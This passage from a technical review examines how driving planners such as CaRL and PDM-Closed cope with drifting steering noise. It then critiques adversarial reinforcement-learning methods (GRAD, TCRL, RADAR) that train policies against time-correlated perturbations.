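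Replanning probably also contributes to the slow drift in the example. A path planner normally starts each new path from the car's current position. If the new path runs parallel to the lane instead of leading back to the centre, the tracking controller has almost no error to correct, and the car keeps the offset until the next push adds to it. PDM-Closed is less exposed to this because all its paths follow the lane. Canevaro and colleagues also credit its lane-following rules with preventing the gradual drift into a collision, though PDM-Closed still loses 22 points under strong drifting noise. In its internal simulation, the car executes each command exactly, which may make narrow gaps look safer than they are.

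### Why CaRL may recover better

CaRL trained in closed loop and explored by choosing its actions partly at random, so it often had to correct its own odd steering. Canevaro and colleagues consider this practice the likely reason for its robustness. The version they tested had plenty of it, training for a billion simulation steps, or about three years of continuous driving. But the random part of each action was drawn anew at every step, so CaRL practiced correcting something like white noise and not drift.

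The reward is another possible explanation. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a standard version, which scores 91.3 without noise, and a tuned version, which scores 93.9. The drift track evidently used the tuned version, whose reward combines progress, time to collision, speed and comfort in the same 5:5:4:2 ratio as the nuPlan score. CaRL was therefore trained for the quantity that the benchmark uses to rank it, while the imitation planners were trained to resemble human drivers.

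PDM-Closed also chooses its paths by nearly the same formula as the score, yet it loses three times as many points as CaRL, so a reward that matches the score can't be the whole explanation. Unlike the score, CaRL's standard reward gives less for progress once the car is more than 0.5 m from the centre of its lane, and nothing on a lane marking. This penalty gives the planner a direct reason to return to the centre. The changes that Jaeger and colleagues describe for the tuned version leave the penalty in place.

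The best evidence for closed-loop training comes from *DriveMLP*, a small planner also trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward measures how closely the car follows the recorded human driver's position and speed, and does not include the nuPlan score. Without noise, the same network scores 32.4 in reactive traffic when trained by ordinary imitation and 86.5 when trained in closed loop. Under strong action noise, DriveMLP still scores above 82, while Diffusion Planner falls to nearly 40. A closed-loop planner can therefore be robust without a reward based on the benchmark score.

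This noise was Gaussian and uncorrelated from step to step, so the result doesn't show how well DriveMLP handles drift. It may handle drift well, because it repeated each action for ten steps during training, which made an exploratory steering error last a full second. That is closer to drift than anything in CaRL's training, although the repetition was meant to make the training data more varied.

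*DriveMLP* also reports that giving its planner the car's speed, acceleration, steering angle and turning rate raised the planner's non-reactive score from 78.8 to 90.4. The same information lowered the score of an imitation-trained network from 61.3 to 54.8, and Diffusion Planner is known to lose about ten points when given it. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that imitation learning picks up a misleading shortcut from these inputs, such as continuing whatever the car is already doing. Developers of imitation planners thus have a reason to withhold these inputs, even though they include the measurement that would reveal a steering error soonest.

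CaRL's direct control of the steering could also matter. Its network chooses a target steering angle, which the software converts into a steering rate. If the conversion starts from the current wheel angle, each command cancels the angle error left by earlier noise, and only the latest error remains, typically 1.7° under strong white noise. The tracking controller used by the other four planners may take longer to correct such errors. It is imperfect even without noise. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests, the recorded human path scored 93.5 with this controller and 96.2 with a more accurate one.

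In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the effects of reward design, closed-loop training and the flexibility of the policy. CaRL is the only reinforcement-learning planner in the comparison, so the results are stronger evidence about CaRL than about reinforcement learning in general. A cleaner experiment would train the same network by imitation and by reinforcement learning, give both versions the same controller, and then add the drift.

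### Is the drifting noise harder?

All four of CaRL's competitors score lower under drifting noise than under white noise with the same σ, at every noise strength and in both kinds of traffic. Canevaro and colleagues take this as a sign that imitation planners cannot correct errors that persist. A simpler explanation is that drifting noise pushes the car further off course than white noise with the same σ.

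The simulator takes ten steps a second. At that rate, the drifting noise has 2.5 times the power of the white noise at very low frequencies, despite having only about half its standard deviation. If nothing corrects the steering, strong white noise typically leaves the wheels 7.7° off after two seconds, and strong drifting noise 10.1° off. The ratio is about 1.3. (The earlier estimate of nearly two assumed 20 steps a second.)

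If this accumulated error determines the damage, medium drifting noise should do as much damage as white noise at 1.3 times the medium strength. Nobody tested that strength, but linear interpolation between the medium and strong white-noise scores gives an estimate of the score.

| Planner | Estimate from white noise | Actual score, medium drifting noise |
|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 89.8 | 92.4 |
| PDM-Closed | 80.3 | 80.1 |
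| PLUTO | 72.2 | 72.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| PlanTF | 58.0 | 54.5 |

The estimate is within half a point for three of the planners, which must be partly luck given how much the scores vary between seeds. Still, these planners handle both kinds of noise badly, and drifting noise adds up to a larger error. That is enough to explain their lower scores under drifting noise without assuming a special weakness against persistent errors.

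CaRL does better than the estimate and PlanTF worse, perhaps because they correct at different speeds. Suppose a planner removes a fraction $c$ of the steering-angle error per second. The variance of that error under drifting noise, divided by its variance under white noise, is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{\theta(\theta + c)\,\Delta t} = \frac{5}{2 + c}.$$

With very slow correction the ratio is 2.5, and at $c = 3$ per second the two kinds of noise disturb the steering angle equally. Drifting noise has less effect on a planner that corrects faster than this, because the planner removes each error before the next ones add to it.

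White noise is also a poor baseline here because applying it to the steering rate already makes the steering angle drift. The drift track therefore compares two time-correlated steering errors, and none of its tests uses an angle error that is independent from step to step.

### How much the three seeds can show

Under strong noise, CaRL scores 1.3 points lower with drifting noise than with white noise. Its scores vary between seeds by 3.0 and 4.9 points under the two kinds of noise, so this difference could easily be chance. Its lead of almost 17 points over PDM-Closed is much less likely to be chance, because it is more than three times the spread of either planner.

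Diffusion Planner's average score varies by 7.5 points from seed to seed, which is suspiciously large. If each scenario had its own independent noise, the average over 1,118 scenarios would typically vary by no more than 1.5 points, even if every scenario scored either 0 or 100. A likely reason for the larger spread is that all scenarios in a run received the same sequence of random numbers. Each result would then depend on only three noise sequences, and a sequence that happened to push left at a bad moment would affect the whole run.

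### Short, violent errors and long, small ones

The drifting noise has a correlation time of half a second, so it is much shorter-lived than most hardware faults, but it is much larger. A steering-rate error of 0.3 rad/s turns the wheels by 17° in a second, whereas most of the steering offsets described earlier are around 1° or less.

A real misalignment is also harder to detect. In the simulator, CaRL receives the true steering angle, so it can react to an error before the car has moved sideways. On a car with a steering bias, the steering sensor may read zero when the wheels point 0.3° to the left. The planner could not correct this error from the sensor reading, because the reading would already match the intended angle. It would have to infer the fault from the car's motion, as a disturbance observer does, or keep steering back towards the centre of the lane.

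## Adversarial training against time-correlated perturbations

CaRL and DriveMLP were trained to correct randomly drawn errors. In adversarial training, an adversary instead learns to choose errors that make the policy fail. If the policy can handle the worst errors within certain limits, it should also handle every milder one, including a lasting steering bias.

### The max-min objective and the training loop

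Let π be the policy, ν the adversary and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. Adversarial training looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where the minimum covers all adversaries that respect the limits, and γ is a number just below one that gives later rewards less weight. The minimum is the worst result that an allowed adversary can force on a given policy. The maximum picks the policy whose worst result is best.

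No algorithm can compute this exactly for a neural network, so training approximates it in a loop:

1. Hold the policy fixed and run it while the adversary adds a perturbation at every step.
2. Reward the adversary with the negative of the policy's reward, and update it by ordinary reinforcement learning.
3. Hold the adversary fixed and update the policy on runs that include the perturbations.
4. Repeat until neither side improves much.
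5. Freeze the finished policy, train a new adversary against it from scratch, and report the reward that remains.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, alternate in this way. They rely on an earlier result that a fixed policy is part of the adversary's environment, so finding the worst perturbations is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary doesn't need access to the policy's internals. An older attack made two simulated robots stop, while the learned adversary made them move in the wrong direction.

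The reward in step 5 is only an upper limit on the true worst case, because a better adversary might push it lower.

### What the adversary may do

According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), an adversary can alter observations, actions, and how the environment responds. In lane keeping, a changed response could represent a heavy load or a wet road.

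If the limit on perturbation size allows steering errors that no policy could counter, every policy fails and there is nothing to learn. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) therefore adjusts the size of the perturbations during training. A simpler method is to raise the limit gradually from zero.

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), a driving paper, limits how often the adversary may act, on the grounds that real perturbations are infrequent and constant ones would destabilize training. The limit makes sense for brief sensor faults, but it excludes misaligned wheels, which affect steering at every step.

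Temporally coupled perturbations are limited both in size and in how much they can change from one time step to the next. The adversary therefore needs access to its previous perturbation, which limits the next one. It can receive the previous value as an input or use a recurrent network, which has an internal memory. *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* uses a recurrent model of the system's motion to carry perturbations forward in time.

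### One adversary or a population

Training against one adversary at a time can cycle instead of converging. Suppose the adversary can bias the example car's steering by 0.2° to either side. The policy is the earlier proportional controller, which has no memory and so can only add a fixed correction to its steering. The table shows how far off centre the car settles.

| Policy | Bias 0.2° left | Bias 0.2° right |
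|---|---|---|
| Always adds 0.2° to the right | 0 m | 1.40 m |
| Always adds 0.2° to the left | 1.40 m | 0 m |
| Adds nothing | 0.70 m | 0.70 m |
| Remembers, and estimates the bias | about 0 m | about 0 m |

If the adversary pushes left, the policy learns to add 0.2° to the right. The adversary then pushes right and the car leaves its lane, so the policy learns the opposite correction, and the adversary pushes left again. After each round, the policy looks perfectly robust against the adversary it has just trained with.

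Keeping the old adversaries in a population solves this problem. A policy trained against both biases gains nothing from a fixed correction. If it has no memory, it does best with no fixed correction, which at least keeps the car within its 0.85 m margin.

GRAD, the training method that Liang and colleagues propose, builds up a population of policies and another of adversaries. It adapts a game-theory algorithm called Policy Space Response Oracles:

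1. Run every policy against every adversary and record the rewards in a table.
2. Calculate an equilibrium from the table. This gives each policy and each adversary a probability, such that neither side could do better by changing its own probabilities.
3. Train a new policy against adversaries drawn with these probabilities, and add it to the population.
4. Train a new adversary against policies drawn in the same way, and add it too.
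5. Extend the table and repeat until newcomers gain almost nothing.

The result is a weighted mix of policies, so a car maker would still have to decide which one drives.

### Memory in the policy

An adversary that alters observations hides the true situation from the policy, so the best response generally depends on past observations and actions. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing a target and several traps, where the adversary can shift the observed position by one square. Without interference, the standard policy always reaches the target, but the adversary can repeatedly send it into a trap. The policy is a lookup table, so neural-network errors do not cause the failure. A policy that uses its history withstands the same adversary. On simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues also found that policies with an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, can be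 more robust than policies without memory.

Remembering even one step helps a controller detect a steering bias in principle, because it can work out the wheels' error from its last command and the change in heading. In practice, noise in the heading readings can hide that change. At 20 updates a second, a bias of 0.1° turns the example car by only about 0.05° per step. If each reading has an independent error of 0.038°, the typical figure for the motorway trucks that Cheng and colleagues tested, the difference between two readings also has an error of about 0.05°. Over ten steps, the bias turns the car by 0.5°, which is well above that error.

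A policy with memory can't detect a position bias that was present from the start, and neither can the estimators described earlier. If the bias appears during the drive, the policy might detect that the measured position moved without a matching change in heading. An adversary that also controls the heading measurement can hide this mismatch.

*Active Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Under Temporally Coupled Perturbations* (2025) trains a policy against an adversary that learns to perturb actions at a limited rate of change. The policy includes a diagnostic module that detects these perturbations in unfamiliar environments. The module is similar in purpose to a disturbance observer, but it learns to detect them instead of using a formula. In the paper's experiments, this approach outperformed other methods on several continuous control tasks.

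### Why robust policies fail against a smaller set of attacks

Temporally coupled perturbations are a subset of all perturbations within the size limit. Let $J_{\text{all}}(\pi)$ be the lowest reward that any adversary within the size limit can force on a policy, and $J_{\text{coupled}}(\pi)$ the lowest when the adversary must also respect the limit on change. Then

$$J_{\text{coupled}}(\pi) \ge J_{\text{all}}(\pi).$$

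Liang and colleagues found that coupled attacks seriously degraded policies that earlier methods had trained to be robust, although a policy robust to every bounded perturbation would also withstand coupled ones. A robot trained with one of these methods, WocaR, stayed stable under ordinary attacks but tended to fall to one side under coupled ones.

The explanation is that nobody had measured $J_{\text{all}}$. Robustness figures come from the best adversary that a learning algorithm found, and the algorithm can miss steady attacks. When Liang and colleagues loosened the limit on change, the attacks on WocaR became less effective. The search must have failed, because a looser limit still permits every attack that a tighter one does.

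Steady attacks are hard to find by trial and error when perturbations are independent from step to step, because the random perturbations an adversary tries first mostly cancel out. If it chooses left or right independently at random 20 times, which takes one second, the chance that all the choices match is about 1 in 500,000. The algorithm can also learn from partly steady sequences, which earn some reward, but this signal is weak. If the change between steps is limited, even random perturbations persist, because each has to stay close to the last.

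The same problem affects training. If the training adversary never applies a steady perturbation, the policy learns defences that work only against the attacks used in training. For example, it might learn to ignore sudden changes, which helps against rapid reversals but not against a steady bias. WocaR differs slightly because it estimates the worst-case reward directly instead of learning an adversary.

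*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a search limited to slowly changing attacks can still include the worst one. In the classical theory, the adversary can choose the worst outcome independently for each situation and action. The worst adversary can then follow the same rule at all times, so a limit on change over time does not exclude it. However, the proof relies on this independence, which the paper's own method does not assume. The assumption fails in most real systems, where a single quantity such as mass affects every situation at once.

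For the example car, little is lost by excluding attacks that change faster than GRAD usually allows. In the earlier calculation, the worst sequence of steering errors switches between left and right only about every 3.5 s. GRAD's usual setting lets the adversary change the perturbation by a fifth of the size limit per step, which is enough to switch sides in half a second.

### How well GRAD works

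Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper, Walker2d, Halfcheetah, Ant and Humanoid. The policies and the adversaries both used an LSTM with 64 units. The team trained each method ten times and reported the run with the median robustness, which is fairer than reporting the best.

Under coupled attacks on observations, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the strongest competing method's. On Humanoid, GRAD led by 40% under attacks on actions with the limit on change and by 17% without it. When the adversary altered both observations and actions under the coupled limits, GRAD led by at least 10% on every robot. Without an attack, it performed about as well as the other methods.

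One of the competing methods also trained against coupled attacks, but with a single adversary, so exposure to such attacks can't be the only reason for GRAD's lead. GRAD also trained for 10 or 20 million steps, depending on the robot, while the methods that alternate with a single adversary trained for 2 or 10 million, so longer training may account for part of the difference.

The lead also depends on the attack. In another test, each perturbation had to stay close to the average of the previous ten, so the attack changed direction more slowly. The table shows the rewards.

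| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Halfcheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating training (PA-ATLA) | 2334 | 2137 | 3669 | 2689 | 1573 |
| WocaR | 2256 | 2619 | 4228 | 3229 | 2017 |
| GRAD | 2869 | 3134 | 4439 | 3617 | 2736 |
| GRAD's lead over the better of the two | 23% | 20% | 5% | 12% | 36% |

GRAD still did best on every robot, but its average lead was 19%, and its 5% lead on Halfcheetah was smaller than the variation between episodes.

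Liang and colleagues also changed the robots' physical properties, which is closer to a lasting hardware fault. With stiffer joints, GRAD lost 23% of its reward on Hopper and 4% on Walker2d. With an actuator in Halfcheetah's back restricted, it lost 77%. GRAD compares well with two versions of a method designed for such changes, which lost 79% and 86% on Halfcheetah, but training against coupled perturbations doesn't make a policy tolerate every persistent fault.

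Training took about 20 hours on a single V100 graphics processor for the three simpler robots and 40 hours for Ant and Humanoid. The V100 dates from 2017, so this is a modest amount of compute by current standards. Driving from camera images, which Liang and colleagues leave to future work, would take more. They prove that GRAD converges to an approximate equilibrium if there is a fixed number of discrete actions. The proof does not cover their robots or steering, because both use continuous actions.

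### Slowly changing physical parameters

In the method of Zouitine and colleagues, the adversary changes the physics instead of the observations or actions. The MDP in the title is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. Three physical parameters of each robot, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, form a vector ψ, and at every step the adversary adds a small change:

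$$\psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + b_t, \qquad \|b_t\| \le L .$$

With $L$ = 0.001, the parameters drift slowly. Moving one across its whole range takes 1,000 steps, the usual maximum length of an episode on these robots.

Zouitine and colleagues compare three kinds of policy. The first receives the current ψ, which is rarely possible in practice. The second receives the previous observation and action, from which it may be able to infer ψ. The third receives only the current observation. The proof that training converges applies only if the policy receives ψ.

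They added the limit on how quickly perturbations can change to two existing adversarial methods, M2TD3 and RARL, and tested the results on five robots against newly trained adversaries whose perturbations changed slowly. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches ordinary reinforcement learning and 1 matches the original M2TD3. The table also gives averages without Humanoid, whose scores varied widely between runs.

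| Limit on change added to | Robots | Sees ψ | Remembers one step | Sees neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | all five | 3.07 | 2.10 | 2.90 |
| M2TD3 | without Humanoid | 3.41 | 2.98 | 2.62 |
| RARL | all five | 2.54 | 1.78 | 1.46 |
| RARL | without Humanoid | 3.12 | 1.88 | 1.51 |

Memory makes the M2TD3 version worse overall, but only because of Humanoid. On the other four robots, remembering one step provides between a quarter and a half of the benefit of seeing ψ. A longer memory might provide more, but the study didn't test one.

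The choice of adversary matters even when the policy has full information. A policy that observed ψ but trained against the original M2TD3 adversary, which can change the physics abruptly, scored 1.39 instead of 3.07. Such training makes a policy too cautious, because the policy learns to handle changes that never happen.

Zouitine and colleagues say that their policies beat all the competing methods even without observing ψ. This is true of the M2TD3 version, but the RARL version scored 1.46, below the 1.47 for domain randomization, which trains on randomly chosen physical parameters without an adversary.

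The test with constant parameters is the most relevant to a car with permanently misaligned wheels. In this test, Zouitine and colleagues ran each policy on a grid of 1,000 settings. Training against slow drift raised the average score from 1 for the original M2TD3 to 2.91 for the version that saw only the current observation. On the worst setting, that version scored 1.02, practically the same as the original, so the training did not make it safer there.

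Zouitine and colleagues checked whether the test adversaries were strong enough by tracking their progress over 5 million steps. The damage levelled off on every robot, which rules out training that ended too early, but there may be a stronger attack that the algorithm would not find however long it trained. The earlier robustness figures were too high because stronger attacks had been missed in this way.

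### TCRL and worst-case safety costs

A single reward can blur the distinction between driving's goal and its safety limit. Constrained reinforcement learning separates them by maximizing reward while keeping a safety cost below a threshold. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to coupled attacks on observations by estimating the worst-case cost and placing two constraints on the reward.

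The cost estimate does not need a trained adversary. For each situation, TCRL calculates the range of actions that the policy might take if an attacker shifted its observation by up to ε. It then assumes that the attacker will always cause the most costly action in that range:

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $c$ is the immediate cost, $s'$ is the next situation, and $a'$ is any action in the range. This range depends only on the size limit, so the estimate covers all bounded attacks, not just coupled ones. This is safe by the subset argument, but it may make the policy more cautious than necessary.

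However, the loss function that trains the estimate takes a minimum over $a'$ where this formula takes a maximum. If the immediate cost is 1 and the attacker can cause actions with future costs of 2 or 10, the worst case is 11, ignoring the discount, but the network would learn 3. A policy could then appear to meet its safety threshold when it doesn't. The same mismatch appears in Xu and colleagues' three-page AAMAS abstract, and the proof in the longer version also uses the minimum. The formulas may come from a method that estimates worst-case reward, where a minimum would be correct. The algorithm outline in the longer version selects the worst action, so the code may be right even though the formula is wrong.

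The limit on change is also unusual, because it grows during an attack:

$$\bar\varepsilon_t = \bar\varepsilon_{t-1} + \alpha\,\|p_{t-1}\| .$$

Since α is positive, the limit can never shrink, and once it exceeds 2ε it has no effect. For example, if the limit starts at one fifth of ε and α = 0.1, an adversary that pushes as hard as it can is free of the limit after 21 steps, about a second at 20 steps per second. It can then reverse direction at every step, like an ordinary adversary. With α = 0.001, reaching that point would take well over a thousand steps, so the problem may not arise in a short episode.

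The two reward constraints are meant to make the policy harder to attack. One keeps the correlation between rewards at nearby steps low, and the other limits how fast the spread of recent rewards (measured as entropy) may change. Xu and colleagues reason that an attacker learns from patterns in past rewards. But the coupled attacker in their tests does not need these patterns, because it chooses its perturbations using the policy's estimates of future reward and cost. The correlation constraint could also be a poor fit for lane keeping, because a car's position in its lane changes slowly and rewards at neighbouring steps are naturally similar.

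The tests used two simulated robots, a ball and a car, on two tasks. In Circle, the robot follows a path around a hazardous area, and in Run, it moves fast between two boundaries. The table shows the average safety cost. Of the competing methods, one trained with random noise and another with a max-cost attacker, which seeks the highest cost and has no limit on how much its perturbations change over time.

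| Task | Coupled attack: no robust training | Coupled: trained with noise | Coupled: trained with max-cost attacker | Coupled: TCRL | Max-cost attack: trained with max-cost attacker | Max-cost attack: TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4 | 72.8 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 241.5 | 140.4 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 38.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
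| Car-Run | 30.8 | 34.5 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Xu and colleagues report that TCRL reduces the cost under coupled attacks by up to 190.77 times and raises the reward by up to 1.34 times. Both figures come from Car-Run and compare TCRL with the policy trained on random noise. Compared with the best competing method on that task, TCRL reduces the cost from 0.36 to 0.18, and both values have a standard deviation of about 0.25. The gains on the two ball tasks are much more convincing.

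Removing the method's cost estimate raised the cost under coupled attacks on all four tasks, including from 2.4 to 4.8 on Car-Circle and from 0.18 to 20.5 on Car-Run. Removing the reward constraints lowered the reward on every task, but it also reduced the cost to zero on Ball-Circle and Car-Run.

The coupled attacker seems to have been weak. On all four tasks, TCRL earned more reward under this attack than with no attack, for instance 900 instead of 760 on Car-Run. Xu and colleagues attribute this to TCRL's cautious behaviour in normal conditions, but the attacker could have kept the reward lower by leaving the observations unchanged, which is always within the limits. Its objective also included raising the cost, with less weight than reducing the reward, but on Car-Run the cost rose by only 0.18.

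On every task, TCRL incurred three to four times as much cost under the max-cost attacker as under the coupled attacker. When each method faces whichever of Xu and colleagues' four attacks is most damaging to it, TCRL is safer on both ball tasks and less safe on both car tasks than training with the max-cost attacker.

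## What adversarial training has achieved in driving tasks

Liang and colleagues tested GRAD and Xu and colleagues tested TCRL, but neither group measured whether a car stays in its lane. Few driving studies do. The closest is a March 2026 preprint, *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, whose training method is called RADAR.

### RADAR and lane keeping

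RADAR's simulated car drives along a straight lane for ten seconds, in steps of 0.05 s. The policy receives the car's distance from the lane centre, its heading error and its speed, and commands a steering angle of up to 0.5 rad (29°) to either side. At each step the adversary adds up to 0.1 rad (5.7°) to that angle. The adversary is an LSTM that receives the true state, the last command and its own last perturbation, so it can learn to keep pushing in the same direction. It can also reverse direction at every step, because nothing limits how fast the perturbation changes. The car's motion comes from a model derived from CARLA, not from CARLA itself, and the lane-keeping test has no camera images, traffic, bends or sensor errors.

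An error of 5.7° is closer to a severe malfunction than to misaligned wheels. It is more than 20 times the 0.25° that takes the example car out of its lane on a motorway. The paper doesn't give the speed, but at 60 km/h a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m would need about 1 g of sideways acceleration to follow that angle.

To keep the car in its lane, RADAR charges the policy a cost of 1 for every step spent more than 1.5 m from the centre and aims for an average of no more than 10 such steps per episode. The policy maximizes its reward minus λ times this cost, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a price that training adjusts:

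$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + 0.01\,(J_c - 10)\right).$$

Here $J_c$ is the average cost. If the car spends 30 steps outside the limit, λ rises by 0.2 and the penalty for leaving the lane increases. If it spends 4 steps outside, λ falls by 0.06 and the reward regains some weight relative to the penalty.

The 1.5 m limit is generous, since a mid-size car at that limit in an ordinary freeway lane is already more than 0.6 m over the line.

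After each policy was trained, a new adversary of the same design learned from scratch to attack it. The table gives averages over five training runs, with 100 test episodes each. RARL trains against the same kind of adversary as RADAR but has no safety constraint. RSRL has a safety constraint, but its adversary chooses each perturbation separately. SA-MDP and RS-RL are methods for resisting false observations.

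| Method | Reward without attack | Worst reward under attack | Episodes with violations | Time beyond 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 245.3 | not given | 100% | 47.6% |
| RARL | not given | 164.2 | 58% | not given |
| RS-RL | 214.2 | 182.6 | 62% | 11.4% |
| SA-MDP | 233.1 | 189.4 | 47% | 8.9% |
| RSRL | 239.2 | 207.8 | 33% | 5.8% |
| RADAR | 242.5 | 221.7 | 24% | 4.2% |

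The abstract of the RADAR paper claims up to 35% more worst-case reward and over 80% fewer safety violations than strong baselines. The 35% is RADAR's lead over RARL, which has the lowest worst-case reward of the four other methods with a figure. Its lead over RSRL is 7%. The 80% is also relative to RARL, and it comes from controlling the voltage of a power grid, not from lane keeping. In lane keeping, RADAR's car spent 28% less time beyond the limit than RSRL's. That difference is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real, but it is much smaller than the 80% in the abstract. A revision of the paper added RSRL, SA-MDP and RS-RL, which probably explains why the abstract still uses the older comparison.

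The reported rewards are hard to interpret. The paper defines the reward as minus the square of the distance from the centre, which can never exceed zero, yet every reported reward is positive. The definition must be missing a constant, and any percentage gain in reward depends on that constant, so the violation rates are better evidence.

The results also show that a policy can meet a constraint on average while exceeding it in some episodes. RADAR's car was outside the limit for 4.2% of the time, or 8.4 steps per episode, which meets the target of 10. If all those steps fall in the 24% of episodes with violations, the car averaged about 1.75 s outside the limit in each of them. The 24% may undercount the episodes with departures, because the paper defines a violation as any step beyond 1.5 m in one place and as more than ten such steps in another.

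Without an attack, RADAR's reward was 1.1% below that of ordinary reinforcement learning, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Training took 1.8 times as long. The paper reports 22.4 and 12.3 hours, but two million steps at the training speeds it reports would take 6.2 and 3.4 hours, so the times appear to be in thousands of seconds, not hours.

### How RADAR copes with a lasting push

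The paper's most relevant experiment varies how long the steering error stays correlated. With independent errors, all the methods performed about equally well. As the correlation lengthened to 10, 20 and 50 steps, RADAR began to outperform training with separately chosen perturbations, which led to 63% more violations than RADAR at 50 steps (2.5 s).

In one plotted example with a correlation of 10 steps, the car controlled by the ordinary reinforcement learning policy overcorrects and leaves the lane within 2.5 seconds. With the policy trained on separately chosen perturbations, the car stays in the lane for 5 seconds, until a sustained push forces it out. RARL's car briefly crosses the boundary, and RADAR's stays well inside it.

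The other evidence that the adversary's memory helps is weaker than it appears. The experiment meant to isolate the memory's effect gives RADAR the simpler adversary and changes nothing else, but the section on it repeats the comparison with RARL. A later passage mentions 41% more violations without the memory. The comparison with RSRL at a correlation of 20 steps gives 24% and 33%, the same figures as in the main test, and RSRL also calculates its safety cost differently.

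RADAR's trained policy has no memory, and its inputs include neither the wheel angle nor the turning rate. So, like a proportional controller, it can counter a lasting error of 0.1 rad only once the car is off centre. The paper, however, says the policy learned to recognize slow drift and compensate for it.

To hold the car within 1.5 m of the centre, a proportional controller would need a gain of at least 0.067 rad/m, 13 times that of the example car. A neural network can respond gently near the centre and sharply near the edge, but its steering still has to reach 0.1 rad before the car is 1.5 m off centre. The reward doesn't penalize harsh steering, which is safe in this simulation because the measurements are accurate. With a noisy position estimate on a real motorway, the same policy might make the car swerve violently.

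### One adversary for two worst cases

RADAR's stated goal contains two worst cases:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\xi}\, J_r(\pi,\xi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\xi}\, J_c(\pi,\xi) \le d .$$

RADAR trains a single adversary ξ to lower the reward $J_r$ and raise the safety cost $J_c$, giving the cost half the weight of the reward, although the adversary that lowers the reward most is not necessarily the one that raises the cost most.

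Suppose one attack can hold the car 1.4 m off centre for a whole episode, giving a total squared error of 392 and a safety cost of zero. Another can hold it 1.6 m off centre for half the episode and leave it centred for the rest, giving a total squared error of 256 and a safety cost of 100. The adversary's score is 392 for the first attack and 256 + 50 = 306 for the second, so it chooses the first. The test would then report no violations for the policy, even though the second attack can keep the car outside the limit for five seconds.

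In general, for any λ of zero or more,

$$\min_{\xi}\,(J_r - \lambda J_c) \;\ge\; \min_{\xi} J_r \;-\; \lambda \max_{\xi} J_c ,$$

so a single adversary makes a policy look at least as good as two separate ones would. The gap is probably modest in RADAR's lane-keeping task, because moving the car further out usually hurts both quantities. It could be large if the reward also paid for speed. The adversary could then lower the reward by making the car crawl, which is hardly dangerous.

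Handling the two worst cases separately can cause training to stall. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) constructed a problem with only two possible environments, one worst for the main objective and the other worst for the safety constraint. A change of action that helps in the first environment does harm in the second, so the two gradients cancel and training stops at a suboptimal policy.

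They addressed this by following one gradient at a time, and claimed the first guarantee of a nearly optimal policy for such problems, but have since withdrawn it in an erratum. Finding such a policy is NP-hard even under a common simplifying assumption, so probably no efficient method works in every case.

*Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) criticizes an earlier method for guarding against only the worst reward or only the worst cost, and instead trains an adversary on the two combined. This suits a designer who cares about the weighted total of reward and cost, but it doesn't establish that the car meets its safety limit under the attack that is worst for safety.

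### An earlier comparison in which most methods failed

Adversarial training can also leave a driving policy worse than before. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) simulated a car on a straight, empty, three-lane road. The car started in the middle lane at 10 m/s and had to stay there or change lanes. The policy controlled steering (up to 20°) and acceleration (up to 3 m/s²). The adversary could disturb each by 20% of its maximum, or 4° for steering. A run counted as a failure only if the car left the road, so the study didn't measure lane departure.

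Ma and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with two ways of training against an adversary, RARL and neural fictitious self-play. RARL trains the policy and the adversary in turn, each against the latest version of the other. Neural fictitious self-play, an earlier form of the idea behind GRAD's populations, trains each against the average of its opponent's past behaviour.

Both methods were first run as a zero-sum game, in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's. The adversary nearly always did best by pushing at full strength, which made it predictable. The policy either specialized in that one disturbance, grew too cautious, or never recovered from its early failures. In a second version, the adversary earned a bonus for staying below full strength. This made weak disturbances more rewarding while the policy was still poor, and stronger ones worthwhile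 later.

When a new adversary trained against each frozen policy, the policy trained with both self-play and the bonus kept a failure rate of zero. The ordinary policy also began without failures, but its performance fell quickly as the adversary improved. The RARL policies earned about as little reward as the ordinary policy.

Two further tests added random disturbances but also changed the car itself, which is closer to a lasting fault. One limited steering changes to 4.5° per step, because the team's real test vehicle did not follow steering commands perfectly. The other varied the distance between the axles. Most of the adversarially trained policies were less safe than the ordinary one and earned less reward. Only the policy trained by self-play with the bonus was safer, though it earned slightly less reward.

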